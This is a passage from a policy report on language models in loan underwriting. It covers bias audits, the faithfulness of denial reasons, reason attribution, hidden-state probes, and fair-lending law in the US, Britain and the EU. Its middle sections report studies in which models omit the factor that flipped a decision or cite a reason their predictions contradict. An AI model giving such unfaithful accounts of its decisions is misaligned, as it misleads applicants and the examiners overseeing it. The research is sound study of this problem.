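The researchers also tried three instructions meant to remove the bias. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

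| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, finance version | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Comply with fair-lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

None of the instructions narrowed the gap in all four models, and the examiner role widened it in three. The reasons also became vaguer. With no instruction, "other" was significantly more common for the minority-tract version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. That rose to 35 when the prompt told the model to comply with fair-lending law. Under that instruction, Qwen gave applicants from Black tracts in Illinois fewer reasons than their White-tract counterparts, but it chose "other" for 68.1 per cent of the Black-tract applicants and 41.7 per cent of the White-tract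 ones.

These results may not carry over to the models a large bank would choose. All four models tested were small, and the researchers used a single chat format that Llama, Mistral and Qwen had not been tuned on, which could have weakened the effect of the instructions. Also, no one reviewed the reasons, which a loan officer might do.

### Whether stated reasons match what drove the decision

Agarwal and colleagues showed that a model's reasons can change even when the applicant's finances stay the same. To test whether a stated reason influenced a decision, researchers have to change something in the application, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the model mentioned what they changed.

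In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models mentioned the factors that shifted their decisions on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They used a language model to suggest factors that might matter and to write versions of each application with and without them. They counted a factor as unmentioned if it significantly shifted approvals but the model cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

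Gemma-3-12B, the main model in the Bank of England researchers' experiment, had an approval rate 3.5 percentage points higher for applications that suggested proficient English and 3.3 points higher for those with a formal tone. It usually mentioned neither factor. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.7 to 2.8 points. Adding a sentence about the applicant's religion turned one of Claude Sonnet 4's rejections into an approval. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem when it rejected the application and as outweighed by good credit when it approved it.

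A lender that copied the first reply into a notice would be citing something the model had probably considered, but it would be leaving out the factor that changed the decision. If the applicant would otherwise have got the loan, it is hard to deny that this factor was a main reason. Such cases were a small share of the total. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor. They found no sign that training a model to reason at length solves the problem. One model trained this way had as many unmentioned influences on loan approval as a similar conventional model.

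AlMarri, Juhasz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared models' explanations with estimates of what had influenced their predictions. For each loan in a set of real loans, they gave three small models 21 facts and asked for the probability of repayment. Separately, they asked the models whether each fact would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. They then used Shapley values to estimate each fact's actual influence on the predictions for 250 loans.

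All three models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. Two models' predictions matched that answer, but in Gemma-2-9B's predictions, a high ratio counted in the applicant's favour. If a lender had used Gemma-2-9B and given "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason for a denial, the notice could have named a factor that had helped the applicant.

This is a useful warning, but the evidence is thin. AlMarri and colleagues compared the explanations with the calculation in detail for only two facts, and the explanations matched the calculation for one of them, the loan's risk grade. They asked the model about each fact in general, so a mismatch doesn't show that it would misreport its reasons for denying a particular applicant. The Shapley values are also rough estimates because the model takes so much computation to run.

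The stated reason for denying a loan is often that something is missing, such as proof of employment. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested complaints like this on factual questions, where models chose between several candidate answers and explained what a rejected one lacked. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the text contained the item the model had called missing. Rastogi also added facts that really were missing and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. In a second group, it made no clear difference. A lender could run both checks on its own denials at little cost.

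Even a true reason may be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applied for public housing with assets above the limit and a home of its own, either of which disqualified it. Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets. If the family had reduced them and reapplied, the home would still have disqualified it. In tests of 20 models on rules for benefits and computer access, 37 per cent of the explanations that fully identified one true reason had this flaw. Asking a model to list every reason helped. A lender does not promise approval to applicants who fix the problems listed in a notice, so the flaw would not always breach Regulation B, but the missing reason could well be another main reason for the denial.

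### Reasons calculated from the application

A lender can look for the reasons for a denial without relying on the model's own account. It can start with an approved applicant's application, replace the facts one by one with the denied applicant's, and measure how far each change pushes the margin towards denial. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method of this kind for machine-learning scorecards, which Shanklin and colleagues examine closely. The method averages each factor's effect over every order in which the lender could make the replacements. For the six facts in the Gemma prompt, this would take 2⁶ = 64 model runs per denied applicant.

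More facts would require a shortcut. AlMarri and colleagues used one for 21 facts that took about 440 runs per loan. At $3 per million tokens, that would cost about 26 cents for a short application of 200 tokens and $13 for a full file of 10,000. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of processing a mortgage.

The calculation depends on choices that the regulation leaves open. One is which approved applicant to compare against. Shanklin and colleagues favour someone who only just qualified, because that is the standard the denied applicant missed. The Wells Fargo researchers used a stronger profile in their illustration. Another choice is how to treat factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and high card balances add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally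 between the two factors, so a notice with two reasons would cite the missed payment and the enquiries. Yet correcting the card balances alone would remove all 4 points. If those balances were an error in the credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check them.

The method is harder to apply to free text, because a lender can replace one credit score with another but has no obvious substitute for a letter about uneven earnings. It also covers only the factors the lender has listed. If a letter's formal tone affected the decision and nobody had listed it, the effect of tone would appear under another factor or not at all.

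The safest arrangement available now is probably to let a conventional scorecard decide and use the language model only to word the notice. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned another model's results into a letter. The letter cited the loan's 48-month term as the main problem and compared it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that language models are better suited to this role than to finding the reasons. The arrangement works less well if a language model also supplies one of the scorecard's inputs, because the notice could then correctly cite "income stability" without anyone knowing what had produced that rating.

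### When equal treatment depends on a suppressed signal

In the Gemma experiment, the model held information about race that hardly affected its decisions. A denial notice can still be accurate, because the lender has to disclose the factors that led to the denial, and a signal with no effect on the outcome is not one of them. The lender does not have to explain how the model arrived at its answer.

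The original 1,500 pairs give a rough estimate of how often the name changed the decision. The model denied 2,184 of the 3,000 applications, but it approved 22 of those under the other name. So for about 1 per cent of denied applicants, a notice that cited only financial reasons would have omitted the factor that changed the decision. These cases were split almost equally between the two groups.

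A new prompt could change the share of Black-name denials in which the matching White-name applicant got the loan, without changing how the denial notices looked. Under the "Professional Pedigree" prompt, Gemma approved 78 of 500 White-name applications and 39 of the matching Black-name ones, so the share was at least 39 of 461, or 8 per cent. Under the prompt with the largest gap, it was at least 138 of 450, or 31 per cent. Tripathy and Buckmann asked only for a one-letter decision, so nobody knows what reasons Gemma would have given. The studies of stated reasons suggest that it would often have cited credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, as it presumably would have before the prompt changed.

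A lender can therefore send accurate notices from a model with an internal vulnerability, but only while the suppression holds. It would need to recheck the reasons, as well as the approval rates, after every change to the prompt or the model. An applicant cannot tell from the notice whether the suppression has failed, because the notice covers one decision and the problem appears only when that decision is compared with another.

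### Whether hidden states could supply better reasons

A lender cannot yet find the reasons for a denial notice by inspecting a model's hidden states. The notice has to rank the factors in a single application, but a difference vector gives only the average difference between two groups of applications. Tripathy and Buckmann could not find a recognisable feature for race even when they knew what to look for, so a bank could hardly expect to find a full list of reasons.

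In principle, a bank could build a vector for each credit factor, remove each one in turn from a denied applicant's hidden states, and rank the factors by how far the margin recovered. None of the studies described here has tested this for denial reasons. The ranking would be unreliable if removing a vector damaged the model, and Karvonen and Marks found that deleting vectors outright severely impaired Gemma 3. For a short application with six facts, changing the facts themselves is simpler and easier to defend to an examiner.

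Inspection might eventually help with long files. A bank can swap the name at the top of an application, but it may not think to vary the applicant's university, or a church that appears in a bank statement. Cook and Kazinnik's race score peaked at the name of a university, which suggests that a similar score could help a compliance officer find the words to change. The officer could then change them and run the application again. The second result, not the score, would show whether the notice had left out a reason.

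## What fair-lending examiners would count as discrimination

Much of a fair-lending examiner's job is comparing how a bank treated different applicants, which an applicant cannot see from a denial notice. Federal agencies have recently narrowed what they count as discrimination. A bank whose language model denied more Black than White applicants might now break federal credit law, federal housing law, state law or none of them, depending on the type of loan and the reason for the gap.

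### How an examination proceeds

The federal agencies published joint procedures for fair-lending examinations in 2009. An examiner starts by choosing a focal point, which combines a product, a market, a group of applicants and a period, such as Black applicants for home-purchase loans in Atlanta during 2026. To choose it, examiners look for warning signs such as large gaps in denial rates, complaints, and vague credit standards. They might well consider a bank's standards vague if its credit policy is a paragraph of instructions to a language model.

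The examiner then pulls the files of applicants who were close to the line between approval and denial, where unequal treatment is easiest to hide. Suppose the bank denied a Black applicant with a credit score of 665 and debts that took up 42 per cent of income, but approved a White applicant with a score of 660 and debts at 43 per cent. The examiner asks the bank to explain the difference. It may be enough that the White applicant had large savings. If the files contradict the bank's explanation, the pair becomes evidence of disparate treatment.

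With enough files, the examiner can use a regression, which estimates the effect of race while holding other factors constant:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × credit score + b₂ × debt ratio + b₃ × loan-to-value ratio + g × Black

Here p is the probability of approval, and "Black" is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one. The coefficient g measures the difference between Black and White applicants that the financial factors don't explain. If g were −0.5, a Black applicant's odds of approval would be about 0.61 times (e^(−0.5)) those of a White applicant with the same finances. If the White applicant had an 80 per cent chance of approval (odds of 4 to 1), the Black applicant's chance would be about 71 per cent.

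Language models make it harder to test for discrimination with a regression. The model may have relied on a letter or a bank statement that nobody has turned into a number, so the regression leaves out something that affected the decision. And if a language model produced one of the factors in the regression, such as a rating for income stability, that rating may be biased. Holding it constant would then hide the gap between groups that the bias caused.

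But a language model also allows a better test than either method. A bank can rerun the same file through the same model under another name, which it can't do with a loan officer who remembers the file. An examiner could ask the bank to rerun 200 denied applications from Black applicants with typically White names substituted, and count how many became approvals. Rerunning the files under their original names would show how many decisions changed by chance. The bank would need the exact prompt and model version. Regulation B makes lenders keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months. That arguably covers the prompt, but a bank can't rerun files on a model version its vendor has retired.

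If an agency believes a lender has a pattern or practice of denying applications in violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it must refer the case to the Justice Department. A biased model evaluates every application with the same fault, so a pattern may be easier to show than with a single loan officer. Determining whether the fault violates the Act is harder.

### What OCC examiners no longer look at

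In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact. Examiners will not request or review a bank's own analysis of its disparate-impact risk, according to *Fair Lending* (2025), the OCC's bulletin to the banks it supervises. They still assess fair-lending risk, search mortgage data for signs of disparate treatment and act on what they find.

In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes 'Debanking'* (2025) reported that an internal email had deferred all of the OCC's fair-lending examinations until the end of January 2026. According to Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*, the email linked the pause to a review of priorities at other federal departments and a reorganisation of the OCC's examination teams. It is unclear how fully the examinations have resumed. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists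 no new edition of the agency's fair-lending handbook.

The OCC also scrapped a separate data rule on home loans at national banks, effective April 2026. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Rescinds Fair Housing Home Loan Data System Regulation*, the agency did so because examiners generally rely on data that lenders already collect under other laws. The change probably matters much less than the end of disparate-impact examinations.

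How a bank labels its tests could now affect which results an OCC examiner reads. A matched-pair test compares two loan files that are identical except for a protected characteristic, so it tests for disparate treatment. If the bank labels the results "disparate-impact analysis", the examiner may feel obliged not to read them.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an effects test to apply to credit. Under that test, a lender could use a practice with a disparate impact only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deleted this language, and since 21 July 2026 the regulation has stated that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

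Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a neutral criterion can still be illegal only if it functions as a proxy for a protected trait, such as race, and someone "designed or applied" it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that trait. An examiner therefore has to show both that the criterion stands in for the trait and that someone meant it to. A model's hidden states could help show the first, but they contain no information about what a credit officer intended.

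The CFPB also kept a comment saying that credit scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment. This offers little reassurance to a lender using a general-purpose language model, because the comment concerns systems that meet a statistical definition based on lending data, and such a model would probably not meet it. Unlike a language model's prompt, a conventional scorecard also has no place to enter a name.

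The CFPB's strongest argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, has no phrase about consequences. The Supreme Court has stressed such phrases when recognising disparate impact under other laws. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB adds that an effects test pushes lenders to consider race when they set policy, which may be unconstitutional, and could burden developers whose AI models might expand access to credit.

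The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* answers that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established the effects test. Congress had that case in mind, and a 1976 Senate report expressly allowed courts and agencies to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Regulators appointed by both parties then applied the test for nearly 50 years.

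The opponents' best argument may be one that several commenters based on another part of the Fair Housing Act, its section on home loans. That section bans discrimination "because of" race and has no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The credit law has very similar wording. The CFPB replies that the home-loan section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The credit law, it says, has no similar exemption. This is a serious reply, although the CFPB acknowledges that Congress added the exemption well after it passed the section.

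The courts have not settled whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found, with little discussion, that it does, and two have assumed so without deciding. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether they will accept the CFPB's (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

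Two lawsuits could settle the question. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington in May, challenges the rule on behalf of four plaintiffs. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies with a commercial interest in fair-lending work. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical analysis to lenders and others, and SolasAI as a software developer. As NCLC notes, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on schedule. On 29 October, Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced another suit, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid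 To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the dispute as ongoing at that point, and no court appears to have ruled on the rule's validity by early December.

Commenters had also warned the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The agency answered that lenders still may not use neutral policies as proxies or pretexts, and that any remaining gap in the law was Congress's choice. That prohibition covers a lender that uses a model to disguise discrimination, but it offers much less protection to an applicant who is denied a loan because of a bias that nobody intended.

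### Where the effects test survives

The type of loan now matters a great deal:

| Law | Credit covered | Effects test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All consumer and business credit | Rejected by the CFPB; courts may disagree |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other home-related loans | Recognised by the Supreme Court in 2015 |
| Civil Rights Act of 1866 | Contracts and property in general | None; a claim needs proof of intent |
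| State credit and housing laws | Varies by state | Available in several states |

The Fair Housing Act would therefore cover the mortgage decisions in the Gemma experiment. Under its effects test, an applicant has to identify a policy that causes a racial disparity. The lender can then offer a legitimate reason for the policy, and the applicant can respond by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same purpose.

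Federal agencies are less likely to bring disparate-impact cases than before. The housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. It may have gone further since, because Compliance Alliance's *Lending Compliance*, an index of resources for banks, lists a September summary of a HUD document on the subject. HUD cannot undo the Supreme Court's decision, and applicants can still sue. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which covers non-bank lenders, had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

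State law matters most for car loans, credit cards and other credit unrelated to housing. NCLC finds credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi and identifies California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong ones. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

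Massachusetts has already applied these ideas to underwriting models. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate of borrowers from an applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The company agreed to test its models for fair-lending problems and report to the attorney general's office.

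The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were right, but it shows how a state could approach a language model. The college default rate is a neutral number with an obvious link to repayment. The state objected to its effect and to the lack of testing, and did not have to find an employee who wanted to exclude anyone.

States can take such cases to court, even against national banks. In 2009 the Supreme Court allowed New York's attorney general to sue national banks under the state's fair-lending law, but not to issue his own subpoenas for their records. States may have less room to bring these cases in the future, because Cooley notes that the president ordered a review in April 2025 of whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

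### Equal decisions with a hidden racial signal

A bank that used Gemma with its original prompt would face little risk under any of these laws, because the model approved the two groups at almost the same rate. Disparate treatment requires a difference in treatment, and disparate impact a disproportionate effect. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", so an applicant could argue that this includes the model's internal processing. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because a loan officer who notices that a name is typically Black, but makes the same decision they would have made otherwise, has not discriminated.

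Equal totals don't rule out every discrimination claim, though, because the law protects individuals. In 12 of the 1,500 pairs, Gemma approved the White-name version and denied the Black-name one, and in 10 others it did the reverse. A bank that denies someone because of race can't excuse the denial by pointing to another person who benefited. A real Black applicant denied in one of those 12 pairs might have a claim of disparate treatment if race caused the difference.

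The bank could answer that changing any name may change the decision in a borderline case. To check, it could swap each name for others from the same group. If decisions changed just as often between two typically White names, race would be a poor explanation for the 12 denials. This test uses only the model's decisions and would be more useful to both sides than the steering results. Steering shows what the model does after someone has altered its hidden states, whereas an applicant has to show what happened to a real application. The steering results give the examiner a reason to ask for more tests but don't prove a violation.

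### Ordinary fine-tuning that opens a gap

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model on its own loan files to follow its lending policy. A later matched-pair test shows that the model approves 30 per cent of applications with White names and 24 per cent of otherwise identical applications with Black names. (The figures are invented.) Nobody at the bank wanted or knew about this difference.

Lawyers could describe the same facts in two ways. They could say the model treats people differently because of race, since it denies a loan when the only change is a typically Black name. The federal agencies said in a 1994 joint policy statement that disparate treatment does not require prejudice or any conscious intention beyond the difference in treatment itself, so the matched-pair result would be most of the evidence needed to show discrimination. Lawyers could also say the bank adopted a neutral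 practice of running every application through one model, and the name became a proxy that nobody designed or applied to disadvantage anyone. The CFPB's new comment would then protect the bank.

The CFPB did not say which account fits a language model. The first account seems more convincing when only the name has changed. A minimum loan size is a neutral criterion because it measures something other than race, but a name has no bearing on whether someone will repay. The bank's position would be stronger if the gap came from a factor such as time in the current job, which is somewhat related to credit risk.

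Internal evidence could help most in this case. An examiner could have the bank remove the racial difference vector from the model's hidden states and rerun the test. If the gap closed, and removing random vectors of the same length did not close it, race would be a better explanation than a quirk of spelling. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning might also help the bank by tracing the gap to its training files, which would support its claim that the bias was accidental. But that defence would be much stronger against a claim of intentional discrimination than against one based on discriminatory effects.

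For a mortgage, the applicant would not need to prove intent. The fine-tuning is a specific policy that caused the gap, and the previous version of the model is an obvious alternative. The bank would have to argue that the new version is materially better at predicting defaults. If the loan were for a car, the applicant would have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Act.

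### A prompt that tells the model to weigh names or background

The prompt that produced the largest gap in the Gemma search told the model to consider the applicant's name and regional markers. This is the easiest of the four cases for an examiner because there is a written instruction and a large difference in how the model treated otherwise identical applications. A lender would struggle to explain how a name bears on creditworthiness except as a sign of the applicant's background. It might say it was checking for fraud, as it could with the prompt that asked whether the applicant's name and location fitted together. But identity documents are a better check for fraud, and a judgement about which names belong in which places is close to a judgement about race.

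The "Professional Pedigree" prompt is harder to judge because the criterion is neutral on its face and a lender has some reason to care about a borrower's career. Under the CFPB's comment, an examiner would need evidence that someone chose the phrase to favour or exclude a group. The most useful evidence would be earlier drafts, emails and test results, and the model's hidden states would add little.

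An examiner should also check what information the model had. The Gemma applications contained no employer, job title or education, so when told to weigh pedigree, the model could only infer it from the name, income and county. It approved twice as many White-name applications as Black-name ones with the same finances. For a mortgage, that would be a strong disparate-impact case, because the lender could hardly defend a measure of professional background that used no information about the applicant's profession. If the applications had included employment records, the lender would have a better defence, and the examiner would need new pairs of applications with identical employment records.

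An applicant would have trouble starting either case because the denial notice doesn't include the prompt, and most people will never learn that one exists. The applicant would probably depend on an examiner, a state investigation or a lawsuit in which a court ordered the bank to disclose the prompt.

### Neighbourhood composition among the inputs

In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, the prompt included the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, and Llama denied far more applications from minority areas. The official interpretation of Regulation B treats the race of other residents in the neighbourhood as a prohibited basis when a property there secures the loan, so the figure is not neutral just because it describes a place. The 2026 rule left that part of the interpretation unchanged.

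The regulation allows lenders to consider information as long as they don't use it to discriminate, so giving the model the neighbourhood's minority share is not automatically a violation. But if changing only that figure turns an approval into a denial, the lender has a disparate-treatment problem, and examiners don't need a theory about proxies to establish it. The obvious remedy is to delete the line that gives the figure. Mistral's denial rates barely changed with the neighbourhood, so a lender using it would be in a better position on denials, but would still have to explain why the model received the figure.

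A postcode or street address, by contrast, is neutral on its face, and a mortgage lender needs to know where the house is. If the model has learned which postcodes have mostly Black residents, the postcode may be a proxy for race even though nobody intended it to be. That would satisfy only half of the CFPB's test. Under the Fair Housing Act, an applicant could base a claim on the effect, and the lender would have to show that the address provided useful information that the appraisal and the loan-to-value ratio did not.

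Evidence from inside the model could help an examiner here. Cook and Kazinnik's race score rose at the name of a university, and a similar score might rise at a postcode. If it did, the examiner could have the bank vary the postcode while holding the property value constant. A score that did not rise would be weaker evidence in the lender's favour, because a method can miss racial information that the model contains.

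### A lender that knows of the weakness and does nothing

In each of these cases, what the lender knew could affect whether a court found intent. Suppose the validators warn a bank in their memo that its model treats applicants equally under one prompt but might not under another, and the bank changes nothing. That alone would probably not show intent to discriminate, since no applicant has yet received a different decision. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring, the Supreme Court held that intent requires choosing a policy at least partly because of its harm to a group, not just being aware of its consequences.

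The bank's position gets worse if it then adopts the "Professional Pedigree" prompt without testing it, because it had a specific warning and the test would have cost very little. An applicant could call this reckless and cite the CFPB, which wrote in explaining the Act's provision on punitive damages that "even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior". A lender would answer that this remark concerns how severely to punish a violation, and that the comment on proxies requires an intention to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected trait. It is not obvious that ignoring a risk meets that requirement.

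If the bank tests the prompt, finds that it halves approvals for Black names and keeps using it, the inference of intent becomes much stronger. Under *Feeney*, the bank could still argue that it kept the prompt for another reason, but that reason would have to be a good one, especially if a differently worded prompt would have served the same purpose.

The law could therefore reward a bank for not testing, because a bank cannot knowingly keep a prompt whose effects it never measured. Regulation B partly corrects this with a privilege for self-tests. Agencies and applicants generally cannot obtain or use the results of a qualifying test, such as one with invented applicants, as long as the lender takes corrective action when the test shows a likely violation.

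The privilege is less suited to an internal vulnerability. A steering test doesn't reveal a likely violation, so it might not trigger a duty to correct anything. If such a test qualifies for the privilege, which no court seems to have decided, a bank could perhaps keep the memo from examiners and leave the model unchanged. In Massachusetts, however, the attorney general treated Earnest's failure to test as part of the wrongdoing, so a lender there would gain little by not testing.

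The memo would also make it harder for the bank to explain why it left applicants' names in the prompt. If the bank knew the model could respond to names and still supplied them without a reason, it would be much less credible in claiming that any later gap was an accident.

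## How supervisors in Britain, Europe, Canada and Singapore would treat the same evidence

A bank in London, Frankfurt, Toronto or Singapore could use the same open-weight model as the American bank in the example, and its validators could write the same memo. In all four places, the main text on model risk or AI covers a language model that underwrites loans, whereas the US guidance of April 2026 excludes generative AI. But this coverage would not necessarily require anyone to act on the memo. Only the EU has written AI requirements for lending into a statute, and it has postponed them until December 2027.

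### Britain

Two regulators supervise a large British bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that the bank is sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checks how it treats customers.

The Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement that took effect on 17 May 2024, sets out the Prudential Regulation Authority's expectations on models. It covers every type of model that informs business decisions, including vendors' models, "regardless of technology". The full text, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also counts systems with qualitative outputs as models, so a language model that returns only "approve" or "deny" would qualify. However, the statement applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models (Prudential Regulation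 Authority, 2023), which excludes a small lender that uses the standard formulas.

A supervisory statement sets expectations rather than rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) wants each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework, as it proposed in the consultation behind *PS6/23*, so it is clear who should receive the memo.

The PRA says less about bias. When a bank assesses a model's complexity, it may consider how explainable the model is and whether its designers or data could have introduced bias, and more complex models get more scrutiny. But the PRA does not tell banks how to measure bias, or whether to measure it again after someone rewrites a prompt. Deloitte's *From principle to practice* mentions feedback to the PRA that fairness and bias in AI models could increase conduct and reputational risks. Deloitte also notes that the PRA's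 statement has no wording specific to AI, so banks have to work from its general principles.

In October 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published a discussion paper, DP5/22, on whether AI in finance needed new rules or guidance. Their feedback statement a year later summarised the replies but made no proposals. In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this wait-and-see approach in January 2026 and asked the FCA to explain, by the end of 2026, how its consumer protection rules apply to AI.

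The most important of those rules is probably the consumer duty, which has bound firms since July 2023. A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The FCA says in its guidance that a firm may not be acting in good faith if, for example, it uses an algorithm that embeds or amplifies bias and leads to worse outcomes for some groups, unless it can objectively justify the difference. Firms also have to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others.

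A US examiner who relies on consumer law must wait for an actual violation before issuing a matter requiring attention. The FCA could argue that a bank's own memo had made the harm foreseeable, and that the bank should therefore test each new prompt before using it. This argument would be weak if the memo contained only the steering result, and much stronger if it included the "Professional Pedigree" prompt. The FCA can also require a firm to pay for a report by an outside expert, which could lead to a representational audit at a British bank without any rule that mentions hidden states.

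Britain has also kept the effects test that the CFPB has rejected for US credit law. Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender commits indirect discrimination if it applies a neutral practice that puts a racial group at a particular disadvantage and can't show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The applicant need not prove intent, although a court that finds the discrimination was unintended must consider other remedies before it awards damages. The Act covers car loans and credit cards as well as mortgages, so a Black applicant whom a biased model refused for a car loan would have a claim in Britain that the CFPB's reading denies to applicants in the US.

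Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive either. If changing only the applicant's name makes a model deny a loan, the bank might face a claim of direct race discrimination, for which the Act allows no justification. The bank would then want to describe the discrimination as indirect, because it could try to justify that.

None of this makes equal decisions unlawful because of the model's internal representations, and a prompt that nobody has adopted is not yet a practice. But the Equality and Human Rights Commission can ask a court for an injunction when it thinks someone is likely to break the law, much as a US agency can seek a cease-and-desist order. The Commission would need better evidence than a difference vector to do so.

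### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those for detecting fraud. A language model that decides on personal mortgages belongs in this class.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services among the fields affected by the delay, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026) names credit scoring specifically. A system already in use by the new date is generally exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A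 bank that started using a model in November 2027 and later rewrote only the prompt might argue that the design had not changed.

Once the duties apply, a bank could not leave them to the model's developer. Under the Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the legal duties of a provider. A bank that wrote a mortgage prompt for Gemma would probably take on those duties, because Google did not supply the model for underwriting.

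Two of the provider's duties come close to covering the problem in the memo. Under Article 10, the provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This duty suits a scorecard that a bank has built from its own loan files, but it suits Gemma badly because the bank never had the training data. The Act limits the article to testing data when a provider develops a system without training a model, but it is unclear whether that describes a bank that only writes a prompt for someone else's model. If it does, the bank would mainly have to make sure that its test cases were suitable.

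Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It must also resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, for example by tampering with a trained model or feeding it inputs designed to cause mistakes. A hostile party who fine-tuned Gemma to discriminate would fit this description quite well, but a credit officer who rewrote the prompt would not, because the officer is authorised to use the system.

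A lawyer could plausibly combine the two articles to argue that a system whose fairness collapses after a small change is not robust, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly. Article 15 links robustness to bias only for systems that keep learning after release, where biased outputs could feed back into later training. The Act leaves the detail to technical standards, and a main reason for the postponement was that those standards were late.

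Under the Act, a provider must repeat its conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the requirements, after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. This rule leaves a gap because a bank that swaps one prompt for another may not know whether compliance has suffered until it runs a test. If it never runs one, it could miss the need for a new assessment. For credit systems, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

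Financial supervisors in each country will normally enforce these duties on banks, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. They will be able to obtain a provider's documents and data sets, but can demand its source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

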